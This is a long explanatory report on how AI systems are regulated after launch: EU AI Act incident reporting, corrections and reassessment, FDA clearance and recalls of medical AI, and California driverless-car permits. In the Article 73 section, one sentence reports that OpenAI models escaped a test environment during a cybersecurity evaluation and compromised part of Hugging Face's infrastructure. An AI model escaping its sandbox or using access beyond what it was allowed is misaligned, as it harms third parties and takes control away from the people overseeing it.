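The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The draft still has placeholders for some of its examples.

The deadline depends on the type of harm:

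| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider learns of the incident |
| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are maximum time limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first. The report normally goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred.

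An infringement can count as widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the provider's own. If the company is German and its model rejects people in France and Spain for the same reason, the reporting deadline might fall from 15 days to 2. This is uncertain because the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions.

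The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before altering the system in any way that could hinder a later inquiry into the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations are software updates, overwritten training data and edited log files. An engineer would probably first think of retraining the model on better data, which could destroy the evidence. Suspending the model stops the harm and preserves the evidence.

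For medical devices, and for providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws, the duty under Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73 also does not cover accidents before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

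### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 20, a provider must take corrective action as soon as it has reason to think that its system does not meet the requirements, even if there has been no serious incident. It can repair, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so banks that already have the credit model could go on using it. A recall takes the model back from those banks or switches it off. The provider must tell its distributors and, where relevant, the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities and any notified body that issued a certificate.

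If the provider does too little, the authority can step in under Article 79. It must evaluate any system that it has sufficient reason to think presents such a risk. If the system breaches the Act, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and other member states then follow unless one of them or the Commission objects. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action against a system that is dangerous despite meeting every requirement, so a valid certificate does not guarantee that a system can stay on the market.

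For the credit model, 15 working days may be enough to change a threshold or remove a variable, but probably not to collect new data, retrain the model and test it properly. The provider may therefore have to withdraw the model and repair it later.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Repairs and improvements change the system that the provider assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will use the new version. Article 3, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose.

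A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the technical file and assessing them at the start. Article 43(4) explicitly allows this for systems that continue to learn after launch. For other planned updates, the provider has to rely on the general definition of "substantial modification", which also excludes changes the provider foresaw. US regulators accept similar change plans for medical AI but review them, while for most Annex III systems in the EU, nobody outside the company has to review the plan.

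*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later changes. CERRE also describes several changes to a hiring tool that are hard to classify. An employer might lower the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview without altering the code. A vendor might replace the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer, much more accurate version. Whether either change counts as substantial depends largely on what the provider wrote in the original file.

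The definition of substantial modification works least well where several systems depend on each other. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with a lower alarm threshold for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system as planned, which improves its scores for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different from those the second vendor tested its system on, so the monitoring system may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Monitoring interactions under Article 72 might reveal the problem, but only if the hospital or one of the vendors looks at both systems together.

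As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### A credit-scoring model that changes twice

Suppose a company states in its technical file that its model scores salaried employees and that it will retrain the model every three months on new data of the same kind. It also sets limits in the file for each new version. In at least 78% of pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the model must give the better score to the one who repaid. Approval rates for men and women with similar finances may differ by no more than three percentage points.

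The first retrained version reaches 80%, with a gap of two points. The company planned this change and the result is within the limits, so it can release the version without a new assessment. The next version is more accurate, at 82%, but probably less fair, because the gap grows to six points. The company can discard this version and try again. If the company releases it, it would probably need a new assessment, because it can no longer claim to have foreseen the change and the larger gap puts its compliance with the rules on bias in doubt.

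The company then offers the model to banks for use on self-employed applicants, without changing any code. These applicants' incomes vary more, and the model was not trained on data about them. The intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider has described, in this case use on salaried employees. The extension changes that purpose and was not in the plan, so it is a substantial modification. The company must analyse the new risks, obtain representative data, repeat its tests, rewrite the instructions and sign a new declaration. Since credit scoring falls under internal control, the company does all this itself.

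If the original file had said "people applying for a loan", the company could argue that the purpose had not changed and no reassessment was needed. But it would then have needed representative data on everyone that description covers, including the self-employed, from the beginning. Without that data, its first declaration was probably wrong, and Article 20 requires it to correct the problem.

If a bank extends the model on its own initiative, it becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25 and must carry out the assessment. The original company must give the bank the necessary documentation and technical access and tell it about known failures. The 2026 amendments spell out this duty and add a fine for breaching it.

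### Is it still the same system?

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that all these rules depend on the philosophical question of whether an updated system is still the one the provider assessed. Someone has to answer that question to decide whether the old assessment still applies. Comparing the system's parts will not settle it, because retraining can change every number inside a model while the model goes on doing the same job.

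Ferrario adapts an account of tools and machines by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, which identifies them by what they are for and how they are supposed to work. An AI system has a function *F*, such as scoring loan applicants. It has a "trustworthiness profile" *P*, the list of things its provider has committed to, such as accuracy and fairness, with a measure for each. And it has a "trustworthiness level" *L*, which combines those measures into one result. The system at time *t*₂ is the same as at time *t*₁ if and only if

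*F*(*t*₁) = *F*(*t*₂), *P*(*t*₁) = *P*(*t*₂) and *L*(*t*₁) = *L*(*t*₂).

Ferrario proposes a few broad levels, such as high, medium and low, so that small fluctuations don't create a new system every day. A provider would consider a new assessment when the system moves from one level to another.

Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed. On Ferrario's account, the fairness constraints and explanations alter the profile, so this is a new system unless the provider had planned them.

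The account fits the Act's definition fairly well. A change of function corresponds to a change of intended purpose, and the profile corresponds to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The account also deals well with gradual change. If ten updates each widen the gap between men and women by one percentage point, each change looks small compared with the previous version, but together they widen the gap by ten points. Comparing each version with fixed levels set at the first assessment would show the total increase.

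The combined level is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose *L* is the average of an accuracy score and a fairness score. If a credit model's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while its fairness falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the average stays at 0.85, so the model counts as the same system although it has become less fair. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one dimension may be tolerable if the others remain high. The Act does not allow such trade-offs, because a system must meet each requirement separately. Ferrario's framework also allows *L* to be the lowest score, which would avoid this problem. But the provider would propose the formula and has a reason to choose one that rarely triggers a reassessment.

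Ferrario's criterion also counts a system as new in some cases that the Act handles better. In a recession, a credit model can become much less accurate although nobody has changed it. Its level falls, so under Ferrario's criterion it is a new system and needs a new assessment. Under the Act, the model has not been modified, but the provider must correct it if it no longer meets the requirements. Correction is more useful, since the monitoring data have already shown what a new assessment would find. Read strictly, the criterion would also count a system as new if its level rose from medium to high.

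Ferrario also claims that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. If a company sells the credit model under three names and an authority finds a fault in one after an incident, the authority needs to know whether to order the repair of all three. The 2026 amendments make this gap more important because their exemption for older systems covers every unit of the same "type and model" but does not define either word.

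It is less clear that Ferrario's criterion fills the gap. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two airports equally accurate face recognition systems but charges more for the faster one. The authorities think speed is irrelevant because passengers are queuing anyway. Under Ferrario's criterion, the two systems differ if speed is among the vendor's documented commitments. A vendor could therefore make a system count as different by adding a measure to its documents.

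Ferrario presents the paper as a conceptual contribution and does not test the criterion on real assessments. The practical recommendations are for providers to state the intended purpose precisely enough to test and to report performance in a standard format. Both would help an authority check the credit company's decisions, whether or not it accepts the theory of identity.

### Who enforces these duties

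National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. For banks, the authority is usually the financial supervisor. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, but Niestadt reports delays, and it is unclear how many countries are ready now. A weak authority is a serious problem when a provider has assessed its own system, because the authority may be the only outsider with the power to demand the provider's documentation.

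Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the file if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, they must request it through the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating the surname case would therefore depend on an authority that may have few staff or little experience.

The AI Office alone supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The second category has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for systems provided by police, border authorities and banks, which stay under their existing supervisors. For example, if a bank builds a credit-scoring system, its national supervisor remains in charge. If an AI company builds one on its own model and sells it to banks, the AI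 Office supervises the company and national authorities supervise the banks.

The AI company would also report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the country where they occurred. The AI Office must pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the model has rejected applicants in Spain, the amendment does not require the AI Office to tell the Spanish authority. The Spanish authority may then have to rely on the Spanish bank's report.

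The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that one of these systems needs before launch. It must have notified bodies carry out the assessment on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. This affects biometric systems but not credit scoring, which providers assess themselves. The provider applies to the Commission instead of choosing its own assessor, which should reduce the temptation to look for a lenient one.

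The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve data. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

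The AI Office has already begun to look into incidents at the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. The detailed procedure for cases about AI systems was still in draft that month. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support the draft but ask for third parties who give the Commission information to be better protected.

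## Medical AI in the United States: clearance by the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised medical devices that contain AI since 1995, whereas the EU has yet to apply its pre-launch requirements to high-risk AI systems. A company usually has to send the FDA its evidence and wait for a decision before selling such a device. There are now enough recalls and incident reports to study how these devices perform after launch.

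### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the body in some other way without acting mainly as a drug does. Software that analyses retinal images is therefore a device if it is meant to detect disease, but not if it is meant to control entry to a building.

In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises doctors, known as clinical decision support. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions:

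- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from instruments such as heart monitors;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or clinical guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

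The first condition excludes most AI in radiology. The last one excludes software for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check the reasoning. The FDA gives the example of software that indicates whether to transfer a patient with a suspected stroke to a major stroke centre, which is a device even though it analyses only the radiologist's report and not the scan.

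The FDA relaxed its policy in January 2026. It still considers software that gives one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, to be a device. But it no longer intends to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA gives pairs of examples to show the limits:

| The FDA does not intend to require clearance | The FDA still requires clearance |
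|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and recent treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a treatment pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

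According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 policy, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute and so held back useful tools. The new policy has drawn criticism for how the FDA made it. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls it unusual to make such changes without asking for public comment.

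The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This bias is worst under time pressure, but a doctor with plenty of time may also find one confident recommendation harder to question than a list. The company decides for itself whether its software qualifies for exemption, and it does not have to notify anyone. An EU provider that exempts its own system must at least register it.

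*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites the failure of the Epic Sepsis Model in arguing for stricter clearance. More than half of US hospitals used the model, which was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. But Epic had introduced the model without any FDA clearance. The FDA's guidance now lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, so the example is better evidence for enforcing the existing clearance requirement than for making it stricter.

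### Three risk classes and three routes to market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I contains low-risk products, such as tongue depressors, and most need no review before sale. Class II contains moderate-risk products, including most medical AI. Class III contains the highest-risk products, such as implants that keep a patient alive. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device already exists.

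| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | Usual evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II, with a similar device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, called the predicate | A comparison with the predicate and accuracy tests, often on stored data |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right | Accuracy tests, often with clinical data |
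| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, at the strictest level of review | Clinical studies, plus proof that manufacturing meets quality rules |

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and is as safe and effective. Its technology may differ, as long as the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that enters the market through De Novo can become the predicate for later ones, so only the first of its kind has to take that route.

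The FDA publishes a list of authorised products, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Two years earlier, the list had about 950. Each entry's submission number begins with letters that show the device's route to authorisation, K for 510(k), DEN for De Novo or P for premarket approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all the devices came through 510(k). The FDA's control of medical AI therefore depends mostly on how well 510(k) works.

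### A stroke tool from test to clearance

Suppose a company develops software that looks for blocked arteries on CT scans of the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. The FDA authorised the first tool of this kind, Viz.ai's ContaCT, through De Novo in 2018, so the company can use 510(k) and name an existing tool as its predicate.

The company must first state the software's intended use. It writes that the software moves adults' scans with suspected blockages to the front of the specialist's queue, and that a specialist still reads every scan. This matches the predicate's intended use. Claiming that the software could rule out a stroke would be a different intended use and would require much stronger evidence.

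Next it collects 400 stored scans from five hospitals that supplied no training data. Specialists who do not see the software's output judge that 160 of the scans show a blockage. The software flags 144 of these, so its sensitivity, the share of blockages it catches, is 90%. It correctly leaves 228 of the other 240 scans unflagged, so its specificity is 95%.

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from 84% to 94% for sensitivity and from 91% to 97% for specificity. If the company and the FDA agreed beforehand that both lower limits must exceed 80%, the software passes. The result is much less certain for smaller groups. If 20 of the blockages came from one brand of scanner and the software caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on that brand would run from 58% to 92%. A reviewer might ask for more scans from that brand or have the company exclude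 that brand from the label.

The label lists the intended users, patients and scanners, gives the test results, and warns that a missing alert does not rule out a stroke. This warning matters because the software misses one blockage in ten. If the FDA finds the tool substantially equivalent, the company can start selling it.

A hospital could still misread these figures. In the test, 40% of the scans showed a blockage, and 144 of the 156 alerts were right. If only 5% of a hospital's scans show one, the software catches 45 of the 50 blockages in every 1,000 scans but also raises about 48 false alarms, so slightly more than half the alerts are wrong. That may be acceptable, since checking a scan takes minutes and an untreated stroke can disable someone for life, but staff who are used to false alarms may respond more slowly.

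Hospitals often cannot make such calculations from the public record. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the FDA's decision summaries for AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. For most devices, neither the summary nor a peer-reviewed publication reported the study's design or timing. Many summaries also left out the demographics of the test population, so a hospital could not tell whether its own patients were similar.

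### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A company that retrains the stroke tool would normally need a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated applications, the company can submit a change plan, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how these plans work. The current version, from August 2025, applies to all three routes.

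A plan has three parts, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The first describes the changes, which must be specific, few and testable. The stroke company, for example, might plan to retrain the software every six months and to support two more brands of scanner. The second is the protocol for making each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests the new version must pass, and the procedure for releasing it and, if necessary, going back to the old one. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, including the risk of bias.

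A plan can cover better performance, new sources of the same kind of data, and certain changes in use, such as better results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within an agreed margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
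| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

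In the ventilator example, the company has to apply again because it could not follow its own protocol, even though the plan listed the change and the software may well have improved. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too. A company that departs from the plan and releases the update anyway can face seizure of the product or a court order.

In the intensive-care example, the company must compare each new version with the original device, not with the previous version, so small losses cannot add up over several updates. Similarly, competitors that use a device as a predicate must compare their own product with the version before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared an updated version.

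The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts to each hospital. Such plans are harder to supervise because two hospitals may soon be using different versions of the same device. If the FDA finds a plan inadequate, it can still clear the device without the plan, so proposing an ambitious plan does not necessarily prevent clearance.

The FDA reviews the plan but does not examine each update made under it, and does not intend to do so later if the company followed the plan. The company records that the new version passed, and an outsider may see those records only if the FDA inspects the company.

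### Reports, recalls and gradual loss of accuracy

After clearance, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain incidents to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The deadline is normally 30 days, or 5 days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

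Companies normally recall defective devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious. A software recall may involve a correction or a warning to users rather than the return of the product. The FDA can also require studies after premarket approval, and can order them for some Class II and III devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences.

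These duties work best when a failure is easy to see. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners and the stroke tool's sensitivity gradually falls from 90% to 82%. Among 50 blockages, it now misses nine instead of five. Each miss looks like one that the label warned about, and a specialist may find the blockage later. No single case shows that accuracy has fallen, so there may never be a malfunction to report. To detect the decline, someone would have to compare the alerts with the final diagnoses over several months. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting categories are also poorly suited to devices that work badly on a new population or are biased against a particular group.

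One study found 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. Only two reports concern the product category that includes stroke alert software. Either these tools rarely fail or people rarely report the failures. It is impossible to tell which from the database, because it does not record how often people use each device.

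The reports are also often incomplete. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, which matters more for AI than for most devices because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date is missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. In two reports, the reporter classed the event as a death, but the description gave no sign that the device was responsible.

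Change plans could fill part of this gap. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will detect changes in performance, including among subgroups of patients, and when they would return to an earlier version. But only companies that want a change plan have to answer these questions, and a company that never intends to update its software may not want one.

### What the recall studies found

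Recalls are a better record of known defects. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list with its recall database. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%), counting each pairing of a device with a recall number separately. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls.

Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls look more dominant than they are because many of the devices were too new to have had later ones, but estimates that allow for this show a similar pattern. About 3.4% of AI devices were recalled in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and another 1.7% over the two after that. This concentration of recalls soon after launch suggests that some faults were there from the start and that better tests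 might have found them.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning a test on patient data. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches, although larger companies might also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

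A newer study makes the link with validation less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. At first sight their figures support Lee and colleagues:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
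|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

But Ren and colleagues also accounted for whether a product was software alone or software combined with hardware. Recalls affected 12.1% of the combined products and 2.1% of the software-only products. After they adjusted for this and other differences, most of the gap between products with and without a clinical study disappeared. For a typical radiology device with hardware, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, respectively.

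Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, year and type of company, but not for hardware. Part of the effect they attributed to missing validation may therefore be due to some devices having more parts that can fail. Requiring validation would still be reasonable, but these studies are weak evidence that it would prevent recalls.

Ren and colleagues also found that the most frequently reported problem among the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 of them. A test on stored scans cannot find such problems, because no doctor uses the software during the test.

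Neither study shows that AI devices are unusually dangerous. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found recalls for 5.8% of devices, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. But a fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed a serious error would look as safe as one that had no serious errors.

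### Generative AI

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA has no separate route for such products and applies the same test of intended use. A chatbot sold for general purposes therefore does not become a device just because doctors ask it medical questions. A company would need authorisation to sell the same model for diagnosing strokes.

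Generative AI is harder to fit into this process than the stroke tool, which either flags a scan or does not. A model that writes a full radiology report could miss a haemorrhage, place it on the wrong side of the brain or refer to an earlier scan that never took place. The company and the FDA would have to agree which errors to count and how serious each one is. The first such product might also lack a suitable predicate and therefore need De Novo classification. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting to generative AI devices, as Babic and colleagues note, but the FDA has not yet shown, by authorising such a device, what evidence it would accept.

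Some generative products may not need clearance under the FDA's 2026 policy on decision support. A language model that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis resembles one of the FDA's examples of software that needs no clearance. If the FDA asked, the company would still have to show that the model draws on well-accepted sources and that the doctor can check the basis for its suggestion. This may be difficult if the developer cannot fully explain how the model reached an answer.

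### Is similarity to an older device enough?

Critics mainly object that 510(k) can let a device onto the market without evidence that patients benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 devices to a trial, and only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or disability. Most of the others measured accuracy. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search relied largely on trial links in the FDA's summaries, but even several times as many would be a small share of the authorised devices.

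Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence carry over from one device to the next, because the predicate may have had little testing. The stroke tool's test, for example, cannot reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 87%. If each new tool were three points less sensitive than its predicate and testing missed the difference, the fourth successor would have a sensitivity of 78%. A fixed minimum sensitivity would stop this decline even if comparisons with predicates did not.

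New drugs face a much higher bar, typically large randomised trials. The best argument against demanding the same of every AI device is the time it would take. Suppose 40% of patients with a blocked artery currently recover well, and the stroke company hopes to raise this to 45%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting such an improvement, the number of patients needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

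The trial would need over 3,000 stroke patients, while the accuracy test needed 400 stored scans. If ten hospitals each treated 100 such patients a year, recruitment alone would take three years. The company would probably want to retrain the software several times in that period. Patients elsewhere would have to do without the tool, and if it works, the delay would also cause harm, because faster treatment limits brain damage after a stroke.

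This argument is strongest for a tool like this, whose correct alerts lead to a treatment that doctors already know works. It is weaker for software that finds abnormalities of uncertain importance, since greater accuracy may lead only to more tests and unnecessary treatment. Even for strokes, accuracy alone is not conclusive, because specialists might become less careful with scans the software has not flagged.

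Companies also have little reason to run a trial after clearance. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not there is evidence of better outcomes, and investors care more about clearance than about such evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the company produced confirmatory data. The stroke company could then launch based on its accuracy test and collect evidence on patient outcomes while hospitals used the tool. This seems better than waiting years for every device or never asking for the evidence, but only if the FDA is willing to let a clearance lapse when hundreds of hospitals depend on the product.

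## Driverless cars: permits, safety cases and suspension

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California must get permits from two state agencies, in stages. The state can also take permission away from a company that already carries passengers, as it did in 2023 with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and in November 2026, when it barred Alphabet's Waymo from freeways.

### California's permits in order

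The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers as a commercial service. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which it is phasing in. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment.

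| Permit | Agency | What the company needs first | What the permit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case and $5 million in insurance or similar cover | Tests on public roads with a trained driver in the seat |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, and an updated application | Tests with nobody in the driver's seat |
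| Deployment | DMV | For driverless cars, another 50,000 miles without a driver | Use outside a test programme |
| Pilot passenger service | CPUC | The matching DMV testing permit | Free rides |
| Passenger service deployment | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit | Paid rides |

The California DMV's rules cover vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car can drive without human help under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car can do so under all conditions. Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road, need no permit, so a company has a reason to describe its product as Level 2. The DMV does not have to accept that description. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows it to also consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media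 coverage.

A company that starts with 20 cars in Sacramento, each driving itself for 100 miles a day, would cover the first 50,000 miles in 25 days. But it must test throughout the "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which it designed the system. If that includes heavy rain, the company may have to wait for heavy rain to finish testing.

To remove the driver, the company must report its collisions and hard braking over the past year, and each time the driving system failed. Its cars must have a link to remote staff, who must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it.

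To deploy its cars, the company certifies that they cannot drive themselves outside their design domain, that they are designed to obey traffic law, and that it is satisfied they are safe. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the agency to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the agency that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The article does not require the car to pass a driving test with a state examiner, as a human learner must.

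The company then applies to the CPUC, which requires a passenger safety plan for driverless services, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. This second approval can take a long time. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California in 2025, but the CPUC did not until August 2026, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). The DMV's new rules do not change the CPUC's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules also allow heavy driverless trucks in the state, which need 500,000 test miles at each stage instead of 50,000.

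A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the company must apply again before making certain changes, such as adding a new area, type of road or vehicle model, changing the operating hours, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most vehicles, each application requires 25,000 more test miles. The listed changes don't include new driving software, so a company can replace much of the software that makes the car's decisions without applying again, as long as the car keeps to the same roads and conditions. The FDA would require a new clearance or an approved change plan for a comparable change to a medical device.

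### What the safety case must cover

California requires a safety case at every stage. The company must argue that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths or injuries, and describe its evidence in five areas. For a car approaching roadworks, they might raise these questions:

- functional safety: can the car stop safely if a camera fails?
- safety of the intended function: if every part works, can the car still see the cones against a low sun?
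- AI safety: does the trained software recognise a layout of cones that was not in its training data?
- cybersecurity: could an intruder send the car a false command?
- operational safety: can remote staff help before the car blocks a lane?

The company must also explain how it tests the system, maintains the fleet, investigates incidents and deals with misuse. For driverless cars, it must give the average and maximum delay in the connection to remote staff. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 190 feet during a two-second delay.

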